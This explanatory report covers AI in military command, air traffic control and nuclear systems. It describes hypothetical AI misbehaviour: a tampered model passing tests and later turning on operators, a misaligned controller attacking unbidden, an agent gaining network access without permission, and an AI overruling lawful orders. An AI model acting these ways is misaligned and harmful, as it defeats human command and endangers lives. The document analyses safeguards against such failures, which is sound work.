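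On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany while the Zurich control centre kept handling traffic during maintenance. The centre's radar system was in a reduced mode, a visual conflict warning was off and the main telephone lines were down. One controller was working at two stations. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the two aircraft approaching each other at the same height and tried to phone Zurich, but could not get through.

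The Zurich controller noticed the danger less than a minute before the collision and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later their onboard system told them to climb, but they obeyed the controller. The cargo crew also descended, as its own system had instructed. The collision killed all 71 people on the two aircraft. Pilots now have clear instructions to follow the onboard system if it contradicts a controller. Zurich had lost less equipment than the American centres did in 2026, but its staff kept directing traffic with fewer checks than usual and without fully realising what was missing.

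### False data that controllers trust

In November 2026, controllers could see their signals flickering. The British software stopped because its designers wanted it to produce no flight plan rather than a wrong one. When controllers lose data, aircraft stay on the paths they were last given, which are usually safe for a while. False data is more dangerous because it can lead a controller to move aircraft off those paths.

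Suppose a controller's screen shows a westbound jet at 36,000 feet ten miles north of its true position. An eastbound jet asks to climb from 33,000 to 37,000 feet, and the controller agrees because the screen shows plenty of room between them. At 1,500 feet a minute, the climbing jet will spend 80 seconds within 1,000 feet of the other's height, and the screen will not show that their real paths cross. If the screen had been blank, the controller would have kept the jets safe by keeping them at least 1,000 feet apart in height.

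Interference with satellite navigation already produces false positions every day. OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and flight dispatchers, reported in 2024 that affected flights had risen from about 300 a day in January to about 1,500 a day in August. Most were near wars or military tension, including around the eastern Mediterranean and the Black Sea. The cockpit map may show the aircraft over a distant airport, or the aircraft's clock may change. In September 2023, a business jet with a false position almost entered Iranian airspace without permission. Such an error can be fatal even without a collision. In 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 after it strayed into Soviet airspace.

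The interference can also cause false warnings that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. Crews who hear "pull up" at 35,000 feet learn to ignore the warning system or switch it off, and may then miss a real warning near a mountain. Their distrust is the opposite of automation bias, and it is reasonable because the warnings are usually false.

No mid-air collision of airliners is publicly known to have resulted from interference with satellite navigation. Crews usually notice that something is wrong and can navigate by ground beacons or by instruments that measure the aircraft's own motion, and controllers can direct them by radar. In 2024, interference forced two Finnair aircraft to turn back from Tartu, Estonia, where the airline's approaches depended on satellite signals. Finnair then suspended its flights there for about a month. Once the airline knew about the false data, the only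 harm to passengers was disrupted travel.

The risk is greater when the same error reaches the people who are supposed to catch it. An aircraft broadcasts the same satellite position that its pilots see, so interference that shifts one can shift the other. A controller who compares the two might find that they agree even though both are wrong. Radar would show a different position because it measures the aircraft's location from the ground. Where hills or oceans leave no radar coverage, the controller has less to check the broadcast against.

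False data can also make the onboard collision system fail. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington received warnings about aircraft that were not there, and some broke off their landings. Senator Ted Cruz later said that the Navy and the Secret Service had caused the false warnings by testing counter-drone equipment. The system should still work if only satellite navigation is disrupted, because it measures distance with its own signals. But it gets altitude from the other aircraft's transponder, so a wrong altitude could prevent a warning or produce the wrong instruction.

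As in missile warning, an AI would be most dangerous in the software that combines the sensors' data. Several controllers could then receive the same wrong aircraft position, and checking with each other would not reveal the error. An AI that only proposed more efficient routes could do less damage, because controllers would still see where the aircraft were.

### What would turn disruption into deaths

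Two airliners can collide at cruising height only if several protections fail together. A controller would have to trust a false position and remove the vertical gap, the pilots miss the conflict, and the onboard systems give no warning, give a wrong one or be ignored. The Überlingen collision shows that this is possible, but a widespread failure does not make it likely for any particular pair of aircraft.

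The protections are weaker near airports. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided close to Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people (The Korea Times, *US grounds flights nationwide after air traffic control communications outage*, 2026). The region had no network outage at the time. The aircraft collided at about 300 feet, where the onboard system can warn of traffic but does not tell pilots to climb or descend, because they could hit the ground. A wrong position or altitude lasting half a minute near an airport could do more harm than one lasting several minutes over the ocean, especially in fog or at night.

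Disruption can also lead to deaths indirectly. In March 1977 a bomb at the airport on Gran Canaria forced airliners to divert to a small airport on Tenerife. Parked aircraft blocked part of its taxiway, so departing jets had to taxi along the runway to reach their takeoff positions. In thick fog, a Boeing 747 began taking off without permission and hit another 747 still on the runway, killing 583 people. The diversions of November 2026 ended safely, but a longer failure, or one that left crews short of fuel and suitable airports, would increase the risk of a fatal accident.

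A failure in air traffic control can disrupt a whole country within half an hour, but it kills only if particular aircraft hit each other, the ground or an obstacle. The Tenerife collision, still the deadliest accident in aviation, gives some idea of how many people one such crash can kill. After the first collision, or the first clear sign that the screens are wrong, officials can stop departures and gradually land the aircraft already in the air. False data could cause more than one accident before officials reacted if it affected many busy airports at once and looked right at all of them. That would be a terrible disaster, but it would kill far fewer people than a nuclear war.

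The danger could grow if the error reached air defence. The American military uses some of the same long-range radars as the FAA, and the FAA's ERAM system is connected to the Defense Department. During a crisis, an air defence crew could have only a minute to judge an airliner that lost its identity on their screen or appeared to leave its route towards a protected site. Grounding other flights would leave fewer aircraft to confuse, but the crew would still lack the airliner's correct identity.

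## What the rules on human control of military AI require

Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on how much of a decision to attack a machine may make, applies to an American air defence crew that has to judge an unidentified airliner. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. The directive also does not cover most of the AI that American forces now use, including the software that ranks targets and the agents on Army networks.

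### Who selects the target

The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find targets, point them out, rank them and time the shot.

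The directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", but semi-autonomous weapons roughly correspond to a human in the loop, and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. The directive permits both, as well as autonomous weapons that nobody supervises, provided they meet its conditions and pass its reviews.

The glossary does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment" either. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon, and then leave each shot to the software. Another requirement is that a weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop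 or get further input from an operator. This limit seems to be meant for weapons whose software controls each shot, since it would matter much less if a person had to approve every one.

There is a good case for this flexibility, because a ship facing a salvo of missiles may have only seconds to respond. The Air Force's 2003 ban on Patriot firing without permission showed how a strict approval rule can take a defensive weapon out of use. But the flexibility also makes breaches hard to prove, because an investigator who thought a crew had exercised too little judgment would have no minimum to measure it against.

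The definition of a target group leaves a similar gap. The group has to be a particular formation, such as one flotilla of ships, and a model of tank is too general. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that a brigade launches against a tank formation seen 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not settle whether the drones may attack them one by one or whether the commander's original choice of target is no longer valid.

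### Reviews, tests and exemptions

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before troops receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the research chief before development and the acquisition chief before troops receive the weapon.

Before development, these officials check that the design allows for human judgment, accounts for the danger to people and objects that are not targets, and guards against tampering. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing. Before fielding, they need results from tests under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to the weapon. By then, trained operators must also be able to understand its displays and switch it off, and engineers must be able to reprogram it quickly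 if it behaves in unintended ways.

Testing continues after the weapon enters service. When engineers change the software, testers must confirm that no critical safety feature has got worse and check whether the weapon might behave in new ways. This is a demanding standard for AI because a new version of a model can behave differently in situations that nobody thought to test.

Many weapons do not need review by the senior officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised autonomous weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, as long as their intended targets are equipment and not people. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably qualify. But the exemption depends on what the weapon is meant to hit, and in 2003 Patriot batteries killed three airmen when their crews believed they were firing at missiles.

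Whether a weapon counts as semi-autonomous also depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to attack. Such a drone can avoid senior review if the Pentagon intends to use it only with an operator's approval. Commanders must get a review before later using it autonomously, but the change itself might need little more than a new setting and a new order. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need, and the directive sets no end date for such a waiver.

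### Which AI systems the directive covers

The scope clause excludes autonomous "cyberspace capabilities", unarmed vehicles and every system that is not a weapon system. Applied to the kinds of AI in use or under discussion, the clause and the exemptions give these results:

| System | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches an area and picks its own targets | Yes | Yes |
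| Drone that attacks only the tank a person selected | Yes | No |
| Supervised battery that shoots down missiles aimed at a base | Yes | No |
| Headquarters software that ranks targets, such as Maven | No | No |
| AI agent that defends or repairs a network | No | No |
| AI that analyses missile warning data | No | No |

The directive covers target-ranking software that is part of a weapon, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes pointing out and ranking targets. It normally doesn't cover similar software in a headquarters, which is odd because that software's ranking may influence far more attacks. Extending the directive to Maven would not involve the senior officials as long as people selected the targets, but it would impose the duties to test and train, so replacing Claude with other models in 2026 would have required new tests.

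AI agents are harder to classify under the directive. Suppose an agent in a headquarters picks a tank and sends its position to a drone, which destroys it. Together, the agent and the drone fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, because the directive defines an operator as a person and no person selected the tank. The drone alone seems semi-autonomous, because it attacked only the target it received. It is unclear whether the Pentagon would review the two together. Just Security also finds that the directive doesn't clearly cover agents that plan and carry out actions in several steps. If an officer clicks to accept the agent's choice, however briefly they looked at it, the arrangement counts as semi-autonomous and needs no senior review.

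The directive mainly governs cases where the Pentagon deliberately gives an AI command access to weapons. It also offers some protection against an AI that takes access without permission, because it requires weapons to have safeguards against interference by unauthorised parties. It does not govern an AI that only reads or advises, and it would not have applied to the contractor's agent on NIPRNet. The officials who check compliance all work for the Pentagon, which has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

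### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the memorandum on adopting AI faster. NSPM-11 does not specify what the new directive should require of a human operator. The update has to account for advances in AI and ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". NSPM-11 defines that chain as a succession of individuals, so an AI apparently cannot be part of it, but the definition does not prevent an AI from drafting the orders that pass along it.

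All AI that the military and intelligence agencies adopt must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system with a human on the loop can meet that standard, and a system that people correct only after it has acted may meet it too.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system troops depend on, or change it substantially without the government's approval. This guards against a supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, changing a model during a war. But a company that found a dangerous fault in its model could not switch the model off itself, so the Pentagon would need its own staff and equipment to do so.

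A separate provision, which may matter more for advisory AI, required officials to write a policy within the same 90 days on AI in national security systems, a legal category that includes command networks and intelligence systems. That policy could cover much of what Directive 3000.09 leaves out. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex, so some of the rules may never become public.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, sent Defence Secretary Hegseth a letter with six questions. Gallego (2026) warned that 90 days might be too short to analyse the risks of changing the directive, and that weaker reviews could lead to more friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also argued that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing an ally's civilians, so that the ally would close its bases or airspace to American forces. One of his questions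 was about friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support systems. Gallego wrote before any new text was available, so his letter identifies risks but is not evidence that the rule became weaker.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September. No revised directive appears to be public, and in October the news magazine Outlook India still described the 2023 requirements as American policy. The Pentagon may still have met its deadline, because a law passed in 2023 requires it to tell Congress's defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

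In April the Pentagon quietly approved a new version of a related document, its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter contrasts these with current practice, in which a person initiates actions, and adds that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". In this report's terms, that is a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop, and possibly out of it.

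A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That reply is about present practice, so it does not contradict the doctrine, which describes a possible future. The published text of Directive 3000.09 would not rule out that future. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, also expects AI to determine what to hit one day, but he said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

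### What the Senate committee proposed

On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would turn the directive's review process into law. A defence secretary could then no longer change the process without Congress. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the provisions, which largely follow a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Republican majority accepted them into the draft.

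The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but added specific requirements. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down, and take manual control if something fails. The system must give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Investigators could use these records to check whether an officer had seen the evidence or only a label before approving a target, but the records would not make the officer look more carefully at the time.

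The bill would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could be as valuable as any of the duties on design. Such a record might have alerted Patriot's operators to its known weaknesses before 2003. Because nobody dies in a near miss, it is also the least harmful way to learn about a weapon that rarely fires.

The Operational Test and Evaluation office would have to make sure that systems work as expected against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funds by two thirds. If Congress approved both the duty and the cut, the office would have more systems to examine and far fewer people to do the work.

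The committee behind the draft still largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons, urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the new technology, and supported wider use of AI agents. The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter. It instructs the Pentagon to update its own directive while considering many of the same issues, and leaves more of the detail to the department. In the summer, Liang judged it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would win final passage. They are not binding until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it.

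The Senate draft also recommends a single command for robots and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced his own plan for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January and to reach initial operations by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. The officials in charge wrote on 30 November that if Congress passed no legislation, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers.

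The command's approved mission is to build and sustain unmanned forces with industry and the rest of the military. This does not put every drone under one commander in battle, but if a single headquarters chose the software for all the services, their drones would probably share more of it. That would be a step towards the concentration that worries Torges. Directive 3000.09 does not limit how many weapons one person or AI system may direct, and its reviewers approve weapon systems individually.

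### How closely projects follow the guidance

The Pentagon relies mostly on guidance for AI outside weapons. A 2021 memo set out six tenets of "responsible AI", including oversight, testing and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed a review by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), called it "a memo" rather than a department instruction.

GAO published the review on 14 October 2026. Its staff surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, out of more than 300 in the department. The projects' uses include identifying targets, processing surveillance and supporting tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* reports that six officials said their teams had identified risks in using their project in real operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets,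 and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

Ten projects are too few to show how common these problems are among 300, and GAO did not choose them at random. Some were at an early stage, when a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans, and most had taken at least initial steps to apply the tenets. Six teams had identified risks, which is if anything a good sign, because a team that reports none may not have looked. It is more worrying that three officials could not say whether monitoring would happen. An AI that passes its tests may still fail when the enemy or the data changes, and without monitoring the failure might go unnoticed until the AI identifies a wrong target.

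Few people are available to help these teams. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the office responsible for the guidance had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI, 29 were unfinished in April. This affects weapons too, because Directive 3000.09 requires AI in weapons to be consistent with that plan.

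GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a formal charter and address the staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* adds that GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the department to act on older AI recommendations that were still open. GAO is the most independent check on any of these American rules because it can examine projects that the Pentagon doesn't discuss in public, but it cannot force the department to change anything.

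GAO argues that responsible practices help the Pentagon adopt AI faster, presumably because commanders are more willing to use a tool they have reason to trust. Hegseth, the defence secretary, sees a conflict between speed and responsible practices. He said in a January speech that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". An official who has to choose between meeting a deadline and following a voluntary tenet can infer that the deadline matters more to him.

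### Code written by AI

The newest American rule is *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War, the administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. It took effect on 8 September and deals with a less visible way for AI to affect command systems. An AI that writes software for a network may leave a flaw that lasts long after the AI has lost access.

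Under the instruction, a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to security or safety. Developers must treat all AI-written code as unverified and put it through much the same security tests as code that people write. They remain responsible for it and must record which models and versions they used. They may not enter non-public code or network settings into an AI service unless the service is approved and runs on the department's own systems. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) connects this last rule with officials' concern about leaks through commercial AI tools.

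This is the only one of these rules that directly addresses access opened by carelessness. If WIRED's account of the contractor's agent is right, using a personal account to write code for a live Pentagon system would clearly break it. To help detect violations, the instruction also requires inventories of commercial software to feed into tools that look for unauthorised programs on the network. Those tools might still miss an agent that uses a valid login.

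The approval rule also depends on somebody recognising which changes are critical. In November 2026 the FAA and its contractor probably saw a router installation at a remote radio site as routine work. A developer could class a change to a message format as minor even though a warning centre relies on that format. For changes that nobody labels critical, the instruction requires a review but does not clearly require a person to do it.

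Each part of the department enforces the instruction on its own projects and can request exceptions. The instruction does not apply to early research software until that software goes into use. An agent that operates a network without writing code for it largely falls outside these provisions, although general rules on testing and monitoring AI still apply. AI may also help with the checking. GovCIO's *Pentagon Eyes AI Agents to Slash Software Approval Times* describes a pilot in which agents handle parts of the process for authorising new software. This could free experts to look for real faults if the agents only fill in forms, but if officials come to rely on the agents' summaries, one AI's mistake could get through because another AI described it as harmless.

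### Promises about nuclear weapons

Directive 3000.09 has no separate rule for nuclear weapons. The strictest American commitment is the 2022 policy of keeping a human in the loop, which appears to cover both the launch and the information a president uses to decide on it. But a president can replace that policy without approval from Congress.

The law is weaker. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress stated that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This is a statement of policy, not a criminal prohibition. It also deals mainly with what happens after the president decides, so a military could comply with that principle while an AI prepared the warning, the options and the recommendation. The Senate's 2027 draft would prohibit using AI for any decision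 to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it omits the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

NSPM-11 may have removed one protection. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework on AI in national security that forbade agencies to use AI to take the human out of the loop in nuclear decisions. The framework accompanied a memorandum called NSM-25, which NSPM-11 rescinded along with "associated guidance". Unless the replacement policy or the classified annex restores the ban, it has probably lapsed. The 2022 policy did not depend on the ban, and there is no sign that the administration wants to automate a launch, but the public cannot see whether another prohibition has replaced it.

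The main understanding with China dates from 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It is a political statement, not a treaty, and it covers less than the 2022 American policy because it applies only to the decision and not to the information behind it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and the two sides described the result differently. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, without giving details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column, *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that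 no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

If Bessent described it correctly, the new commitment is much broader than the one from 2024, because it covers every military decision that uses AI. It may also be looser, because a person could be "involved" by approving each attack, by watching a screen, or by writing the instructions a week earlier. China's defence ministry had already said in March that weapons using AI must remain under human control, so Beijing may see the commitment as restating its existing position.

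Neither government can check whether the other complies. Satellites can count missile silos, but a silo looks the same whether a person or a computer decides when to launch, and neither country would let the other inspect its command software. The promises still give officials who oppose automation something to cite, and a government that publicly broke them would alarm its own allies. They cover access that a government might grant on purpose, but do little about an AI that reaches a nuclear system through an intrusion or influences a decision through an ordinary intelligence report.

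### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Until 2026, their expert group had a limited mandate to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Outlook India reports that states had by then agreed on the basic elements of a definition.

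The convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, had to decide the next step. Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

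Early on 21 November the conference settled on a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument, not just elements of one, and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding agreement immediately, and pointed out that in a General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had called for negotiations. Nakamitsu was disappointed that disputes over procedure had kept the conference from reviewing how countries apply the rules they already have.

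The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A drone strike in Ukraine on 6 July shows how hard such rules may be to write. Russian operators directed the drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, and its software apparently chose the propane tanks as the exact point to hit, according to a New York Times investigation summarised by Outlook India. Three civilians died. One could argue that the operators selected the target, because they chose the station, or that the software did, because it chose the tanks. In either case, the law of war already prohibits deliberate attacks on civilians, and opponents of a new treaty can reasonably say that a ban on autonomy would not have changed the operators' intention.

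Supporters of binding rules could move the negotiations to the General Assembly, where a majority can decide. A treaty made there might be stricter, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join. An agreement under the convention is more likely to include those countries, but each of them can veto the text. The convention also has no inspectors, and a new protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it. Either way, the negotiations concern weapons that select and attack targets. National rules would still largely govern software that recommends targets, analyses missile warnings or runs a command network.

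## Safeguards that would keep one compromised system from commanding a whole force

Directive 3000.09 sets no limit on how many weapons one person or AI system may direct, so engineers and commanders would have to build any limit into the force itself. Torges identifies three kinds of safeguard from nuclear weapons, which have put overwhelming force under the control of a few people since the 1940s. Integrity of command means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Containment limits how much of the force one compromised point can control. Soundness of command checks the order itself, because a genuine order from the right person can still be terrible.

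### Making sure an order is genuine

Around 1960, American inspectors touring NATO bases found allied aircraft on the runway, loaded with American nuclear bombs, with foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. He said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a physicist with the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

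According to the National Security Archive, President Kennedy stopped sending more nuclear weapons to allies until there were plans to put locks on them. His order of 6 June 1962, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), covered every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those that American forces held. *NSAM 160*, a file of papers on the decision, lists what the locks might achieve, from easiest to hardest: stop one psychotic individual, satisfy the legal requirement of American control, or prevent unauthorised use by whole military units at a time of high tension.

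The lock is called a permissive action link. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes it as a device that prevents arming or launch until someone enters a prescribed code. The earliest were three-digit combination locks, while later ones took longer codes and disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Crews of bombers, submarines and land-based missiles also need a code from outside, which arrives only after the president has authorised an attack. Authentication lets a crew check that an order is genuine, but a careless or disloyal crew could ignore the result. With a lock, even that crew cannot fire without the code.

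It took decades to fit these devices everywhere. During a quarrel between two NATO members in 1974, the US defence secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons had no locks. A former missile officer later wrote that the code for American land-based missiles had been eight zeros for years, which the Air Force denies. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a history of American launch authority, says the last coded devices on submarine missiles were installed in 1997.

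A drone force could use two layers of protection. Each drone would check a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, before accepting a mission. A separate circuit would keep its weapons switched off until a person sent a code. The AI that plans the mission should not be able to read that code. American warheads follow a similar principle. A person has to enter the signal that expresses human intent, and that signal cannot be stored in the weapon.

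This would stop an outsider who could send messages but had no key, and a misaligned controller that tried to attack on its own. A commander could still sign a bad order if the AI's picture of the battle was false.

### Limiting what one compromise can reach

American nuclear forces divide control in several ways. Bombers, submarines and land-based missiles use different equipment, so one fault is unlikely to affect them all. Each underground launch centre is mainly responsible for ten missiles, and some locks let commanders unlock one group of weapons without unlocking the others.

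If a single AI controller runs a force of 1,000 drones, whoever takes over the controller gains control of all 1,000. If ten controllers each run 100 drones, with separate keys and connections, an attacker who compromises one controller gains control of 100 drones, and the commander has 900 left to use against them.

Now suppose that each controller has a 1 per cent chance of being compromised in a year. The average yearly loss is 10 drones in both arrangements (0.01 × 1,000 with one controller, 10 × 0.01 × 100 with ten). Some loss is more likely with ten controllers, because an attacker has ten targets. The chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10 per cent. But losing the whole force would take ten separate compromises in the same year, and the chance of that is 0.01^10, or practically zero.

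That calculation assumes that the controllers fail for unrelated reasons. If all ten run the same AI model, part of each controller's risk comes from flaws in the model itself. Suppose that part is a tenth, and that such a flaw makes every copy fail at once.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing at least 100 drones in a year | Chance of losing all 1,000 |
|---|---:|---:|
| One controller | 1% | 1 in 100 |
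| Ten unrelated controllers | About 10% | Practically zero |
| Ten controllers with the same model | About 9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Dividing the force still helps, but far less than it seemed to. Adding more copies of the controller would not help further, because a hundred controllers with ten drones each would still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing together.

A flaw shared by every copy of a model could be deliberate or accidental. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a model someone has tampered with might pass its tests and later act against its operators. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* gives an example of an accidental flaw, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Ten controllers running that model would probably make the same mistake on the same day, and people might mistake their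 agreement for confirmation.

Copies of a model do not behave identically, but this variation does not remove a blind spot that every copy learned in training. Eurasia Review's *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* describes an experiment in which one prompt, run 1,000 times on settings meant to remove randomness, produced 80 different answers because of the way the computer grouped requests. Such variation mostly makes testing harder, since a safe result on one machine does not guarantee the same result on another.

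Using two unrelated models, with five controllers each, would help more. If each model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw, the chance of both failing in the same year would be 1 in a million. Warhead designers use the same calculation for the gates that block electricity from a warhead's firing system. They assume that a single gate would fail in fewer than 1 in 1,000 severe accidents, but they need a failure rate below 1 in a million. They therefore fit two gates that open to different signals, so that one flaw is unlikely to defeat both.

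AI models from different companies are probably less independent than those gates, because they learn from much of the same material. Even programs that people write separately can share mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 separately written versions of a program that judged from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Several versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain, partly because some cases were hard for everybody.

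Controllers can share other weaknesses, such as a software update, a map, a maintenance contractor or a headquarters that commands them all. Dividing control may also introduce errors. *The Digital Battle Staff* reports research in which teams of AI agents without a coordinator multiplied errors 17.2 times compared with a single agent, while teams with a coordinator multiplied them 4.4 times. Those agents spent much of their effort exchanging messages, so the result applies mainly to controllers that must cooperate closely. Ten controllers that patrol separate areas would have fewer opportunities to make coordination errors.

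### Checking the order itself

The best-known nuclear check is the two-person rule. At least two people who have passed medical, security and personal screening must be present whenever anyone has access to an American nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense requires each of them to know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step. In Titan II silos, two keys had to be turned at the same moment, and the switches were too far apart for one person to reach both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

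The rule stops a lone crew member from misusing a weapon, but it does not require anyone to judge whether an attack is wise or lawful. Knight-Boyle points out that underground launch crews have almost no information about why an order was issued and presume that it is legal. The president can order an attack without anyone else's agreement.

Senior officers at the command centres are in a better position to object. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that if a president ordered a strike without an obvious crisis, officers should ask what was happening and would have to refuse an illegal order. Informal checks are less reliable. In 1974 Defence Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to consult him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger before carrying out a launch order, but they would have had no duty to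 obey him over the president. American practice is a much better model for securing weapons than for restraining the person in command. India and Pakistan, where collective bodies make nuclear decisions, are closer to what Torges has in mind.

An equivalent rule for an automated force might bar anyone from releasing more than 100 drones without approval from a second officer in a separate command. A second copy of the same AI model could not replace that officer, who would need independent evidence and the freedom to say no.

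The other option is to have the AI refuse plainly unlawful orders, as soldiers must. *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical general who orders an AI to send an automated corps to seize the Capitol. The general produces a memorandum from the Justice Department's legal office saying the deployment is lawful. The AI finds the reasoning unsound, but does not know that the office's head is an associate of the general. If the AI defers to official lawyers, a plotter needs only to control those lawyers. But letting it rely on its own reading of the law would allow software to overrule the government, and an enemy who could make a lawful order look criminal might stop the force from acting.

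Refusing only in flagrant cases would reduce both dangers but not others. Shulkitas (2026), in *The Discipline of Refusal*, finds that American doctrine tells officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but offers no comparable rule for lawful orders that raise constitutional concerns. In Davidson's example of such an order, thousands of officers each command part of an automated military, and an AI receives a fully lawful order to connect all of it to one terminal. A legality check would allow this, even though the connection would remove the division of command that made a coup difficult.

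An AI that stops and refers a doubtful order to a second person is safer than one that may act on its own view of the law. It can still do harm by stopping, for instance during an air attack. The case for letting it stop and refer orders is strongest for operations inside the country or against its government, where a few minutes' delay usually does little harm and a wrong order could be irreversible.

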